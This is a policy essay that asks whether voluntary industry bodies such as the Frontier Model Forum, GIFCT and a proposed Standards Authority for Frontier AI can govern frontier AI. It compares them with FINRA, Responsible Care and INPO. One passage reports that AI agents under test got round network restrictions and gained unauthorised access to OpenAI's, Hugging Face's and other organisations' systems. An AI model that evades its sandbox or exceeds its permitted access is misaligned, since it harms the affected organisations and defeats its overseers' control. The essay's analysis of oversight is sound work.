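Supporters usually argue first that the companies have the expertise, which is largely true. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource after access to the models, and notes that they increasingly work in the private sector. But governments employ some of these people too. Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing frontier models for three years when it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Officials may also know more than the companies about some dangers. A developer can find out whether its model will describe how to make a nerve agent, but it may take someone with classified knowledge to recognise that the method would work.

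The companies also control how much outsiders can learn about their models. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that outsiders see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary committee listed the lack of legal powers to demand access among the gaps it found. Companies can't fairly argue that outsiders know too little to supervise them while they decide what outsiders may see.

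The claim that law is too slow also has some support. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. Ball also notes that many legal definitions of a frontier model would have missed the first "reasoning" models, because legislators and officials wrote the definitions before developers began to rely on the kind of training those models use.

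However, legislatures can move quickly when they want to. Australia passed its law on violent videos within three weeks of the Christchurch attack, while GIFCT took more than 15 months to get a full-time director. California introduced and passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. Laws then have to be applied, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) found that California was still making important choices about how to apply SB 53 more than a year later. But industry bodies are not reliably faster. FMF members signed their information-sharing agreement 20 months after the FMF's launch, and the promised advisory board never appeared.

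If law is slow, legislators have a good reason to leave technical details to a body that can revise them often, but not to leave that body unsupervised.

Sharing between rivals doesn't always depend on secrecy, although they probably share more in private than they would in public. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. News of OpenAI's incident had reached the public as well as its rivals, so one of the clearest known cases of a developer learning from another's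 failure didn't need a private channel, although the two companies may have exchanged further details through one.

The remaining premise, that imperfect coordination is better than none, is right if the alternative is nothing. But a consortium that forestalls regulation has to be compared with that regulation. It might also be no better than having no consortium at all, and two business school researchers found a way to test that.

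### The argument that such bodies shelter weak performers

Suppose ten restaurants in one town adopt a shared hygiene badge after a food poisoning scandal. The two with the dirtiest kitchens gain most, since diners had been avoiding them. Nobody inspects the kitchens, so those two can display the badge without cleaning anything. Diners who trust the badge stop asking about hygiene, and the pressure to improve falls.

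Economists call these problems adverse selection (a scheme attracts the members it least wants), moral hazard (members do less once the scheme protects them) and free riding on other members' efforts (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). The restaurant story holds only if poor performers want to join, the body cannot detect or punish shirking, and membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell good members from bad ones.

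Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, is the best-known test. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favourably fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association therefore made Responsible Care compulsory for its members in 1989. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of several American trade associations, found that codes like this emerge in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

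The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but set no reduction targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's board of chemical executives could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the board had not expelled anyone when researchers examined the programme.

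### What happened to the chemical plants

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The study was possible because American law requires factories above a certain size to report their toxic chemical emissions to the government.

They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, because a raw total of emissions would have been misleading. The weights were based on how large a spill of each chemical must be before a factory has to report it, so one pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated how much a facility of the same size and branch of the industry would emit that year, and scored each facility on how far above or below that amount it was. A paint factory was thus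 compared with other paint factories of similar size.

Companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business. They were also larger and better known, and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for any permanent differences between companies. But this test can only detect an effect from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. The safest reading is that the programme did not make members clean up faster than non-members, and the evidence that it slowed them down is weaker.

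The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but mostly among companies outside the Responsible Care programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards non-members, which would be an unintended benefit. They also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike to outsiders. The study's findings fit this explanation, but it did not measure whether outsiders were misled.

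By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. An industry body can therefore learn from criticism, but these critics needed emissions figures that companies were legally required to publish, and no such figures exist for the FMF.

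### Why nuclear power did better

American nuclear operators set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful. INPO had few members, and regulation limited the competition among them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown.

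Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can order one to withdraw a model simply because an industry body has found it unsafe. The FMF has a small membership, as INPO did, but it lacks INPO's regulatory backing and limited competition among members, which probably mattered more.

The shelter argument only partly fits the FMF and GIFCT. Weak performers do not seem to have rushed into the FMF, whose members scored well above other developers on disclosure, and GIFCT's difficulty is that the worst platforms stay away. The argument is much stronger on enforcement, since neither body has a published rule that punishes members for ignoring its advice. FMF membership is not much of a smoke screen, because independent researchers still grade AI companies by name, but a certificate that a model had passed an industry safety test could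 hide much more.

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to deploy a model in the United States.

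The US government was considering something similar that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government's plan then stalled. Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarizes a report by The Information that cited people familiar with the talks. According to that report, the White House had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new regulation. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

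OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the body was provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that its target launch date was late 2026 or early 2027. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, and set qualifications for auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, which already does some testing.

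### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, but FINRA's authority comes from federal securities law, which requires nearly all firms that trade securities with the public to belong. If a broker trades recklessly with a customer's savings to earn commission, FINRA can demand her firm's records, fine her and bar her from the industry. She can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, and then to a federal court. The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules and can discipline FINRA.

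The table sets these features beside the plan that journalists described in September.

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Federal securities law | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerage firms | Undecided |
| Power to punish | Fines, suspensions and bans | Not described |
| Government oversight | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None planned |
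| Governing board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Not described |

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, so it would be unfair to say they designed the plan to escape it. The proposed body would do similar work to FINRA, but the plan as reported has none of the four features that make FINRA's decisions binding: a statute, compulsory membership, known penalties and a public supervisor.

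Without a statute, an industry body also takes a legal risk when it penalises a company. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far a trade association can punish its members. If three leading developers declared a smaller rival's model unsafe and persuaded customers to avoid it, the rival could accuse them of an illegal boycott. American courts have sometimes shielded securities self-regulators from such claims because the SEC supervises them. An unsupervised body would lack that defence, so its lawyers might advise it to be lenient.

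In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Courts would be unlikely to give more freedom to an industry body with no public supervisor.

Membership is another difficulty. According to Li, Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, though the Authority would decide which models needed assessing and might include theirs later. Some people in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to new competitors. The planners considered outsiders for senior posts, including Beth Barnes, founder of the independent testing organisation METR, but had not approached everyone on their list. Respected appointees would help the Authority's reputation, but whether they improved its accountability would depend on whether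 the companies could dismiss them.

The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. The body's mistakes would also affect people in those places.

### A second body beside the FMF

The reports do not explain how the Authority would relate to the FMF, which already has a mandate to support standards. Li presents the Authority as having more power to act than the FMF because it could take part in testing. The obvious division would leave the FMF responsible for warnings and make the Authority responsible for standards.

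It is also unclear why three FMF members would create a new body instead of strengthening the FMF. One possible reason is that each of the FMF's six members appoints a director, and Meta's chief executive opposed a standards body. A smaller group can agree more easily, but its standards will carry less weight with the companies it left out. Someone who had worked with the FMF was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution.

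### Auditors first, standards later

On 29 September, five days after the report about the Authority, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms more critically as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

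The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the FMF, did not sign. In early December the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum standards for its internal controls and "aim to have an independent committee of its board" review its compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

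Critics have asked GIFCT for an outside auditor since 2020, so this is a real step. But the order is odd, because the companies must hire their auditors by the end of the year, while the body that would set auditors' qualifications may not exist until 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the announced deadlines covers publishing their findings, either.

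Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from strict rules on who may do them, but the question is a good one because a lenient auditor may win more business when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated. The Council recommends that no AI company's money go towards defining what counts as "safe" or "tested", and that industry pay for shared testing tools instead.

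The Standards Authority could reduce this problem by refusing to certify lenient auditors. But three of the six companies that need auditors would have created the body that approves those auditors. That arrangement might work if people from outside the industry controlled the approvals, but the reports do not identify who would control them. The accord may also change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

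### Private regulators with a government licence

Ball proposes something between an industry club and a government agency. Legislators would let the government authorise several private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer that chose one of these bodies and satisfied it that it had met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Developers could instead stay under ordinary law.

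The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks nobody yet knows the best way to oversee frontier AI, so it is better to try several ways at once than to give one agency a monopoly. The bodies would oversee whole companies, including their internal practices, because a rule about a single model soon goes out of date. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly.

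This would supply a legal basis and oversight by a public body, both of which the reported Standards Authority lacks. It would also give companies a reason to join other than good publicity.

If regulators compete, developers may choose whichever asks least of them. Ball accepts this risk and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to be strong, because the scheme could attract poor performers. King and Lenox argued that this happened with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which gave members a kind of informal insurance because a company could point to its membership after an accident. Ball's scheme would make that insurance formal, so the developers most worried about lawsuits would gain most from it, and they may not be the most careful ones.

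Protecting the developers of certified models from lawsuits would also take a possible remedy away from people who had no part in the agreement. If a criminal used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could still sue the criminal, if anyone found him, but probably not the developer. A legislature can make that trade on behalf of its citizens, so licensed regulation has a better claim to legitimacy than a private consortium that grants its members an advantage. The trade would be fair only if the regulators prevented enough harm to make up for the lawsuits people could no longer bring.

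Microsoft helped found both GIFCT and the FMF, but its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The testing would build on industry standards, with governments keeping authority over the requirements. The burden might fall mostly on rivals with more capable models, so Microsoft's view isn't disinterested. Still, it shows that at least one company with long experience of these consortia does not think they are enough.

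### How far GIFCT's experience carries over

GIFCT's history suggests that outside pressure can make companies reform a consortium, and that companies tend to give governments what they ask for. After the Christchurch attack, governments got the quick, permanent point of contact they wanted, but the database still has no independent checks. If this pattern holds, what an AI standards body becomes will depend a good deal on what officials demand while companies still need their approval.

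The pattern may not hold, because AI failures can be much harder to see. People around the world were watching the Christchurch video within minutes. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The incident alarmed experts and made the plans for a standards body more urgent, but it did not bring heads of government together to demand a particular reform.

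Governments were also in a different position in 2019, when New Zealand and France were pressing foreign companies to remove material that hardly anyone defended. The leading AI developers are mostly American, and the US government both regulates them and depends on them. Other governments have less leverage over companies they don't host, although they can still set conditions for selling AI in their markets.

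Six frontier AI developers can agree on a test more easily than GIFCT's 44 members can, and each can watch the others more closely. But a small body cannot easily punish a large member. If a body with three members expelled one, it would lose a third of its membership and perhaps a third of its funding, and the expelled company could keep building models.

The greatest difference is whether a mistake can be undone. A platform that wrongly removes a video can usually restore it, even if too late to matter to the person who posted it, but a developer that releases the weights of a dangerous model can't recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions exists only if somebody can prevent them. They observe that at most AI companies, outsiders can currently ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee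 identified the same gap in Britain and listed a "power to stop" among the matters for the government to address.

GIFCT gained its independence only after a massacre, and it widened its rules after further attacks. An AI body that improved only after harm occurred might improve too late. This is a reason to build in outside control from the start, even if catastrophe is unlikely, because some failures would be impossible to undo.

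Banking supervision is a more hopeful precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it began as an agreement among the supervised banks, and that statutes later made it binding. A voluntary standards body could be a useful early version of a public one, but there is a danger that legislators will treat it as sufficient.

### Whether sharing information needs less legitimacy

Much of this criticism seems not to apply to the FMF in its current form, because the FMF doesn't claim a right to rule in Buchanan and Keohane's sense. Ten hospitals don't need an electoral mandate to tell each other about a faulty batch of syringes.

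This reply is largely right. The more a body can do to people without their agreement, the more it owes them, so a body that only helps its members fix their own products owes outsiders comparatively little. Such a body should keep its promises, avoid harming third parties and have some way to show that it is useful, but the FMF doesn't need public elections or a court of appeal to circulate a warning.

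Shared information can function as a rule, as GIFCT's hashes do when members automatically block every match. Whether it does depends on how recipients use it, so a consortium that keeps no record of that use can't rely on the defense that it only shares information.

An industry body can also gain power without changing its own rules if regulators turn its advice into requirements. This doesn't make the FMF a regulator, but officials should hold their own consultation before using its work.

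The Standards Authority could not use the reply if it worked as its planners intend. An auditor denied certification might lose most of its business, and a developer whose model failed the Authority's tests might lose customers. A broker barred by FINRA can read the rule she broke, argue her case and appeal to an agency her competitors don't control. Auditors and developers would have good reason to ask for the same protections.
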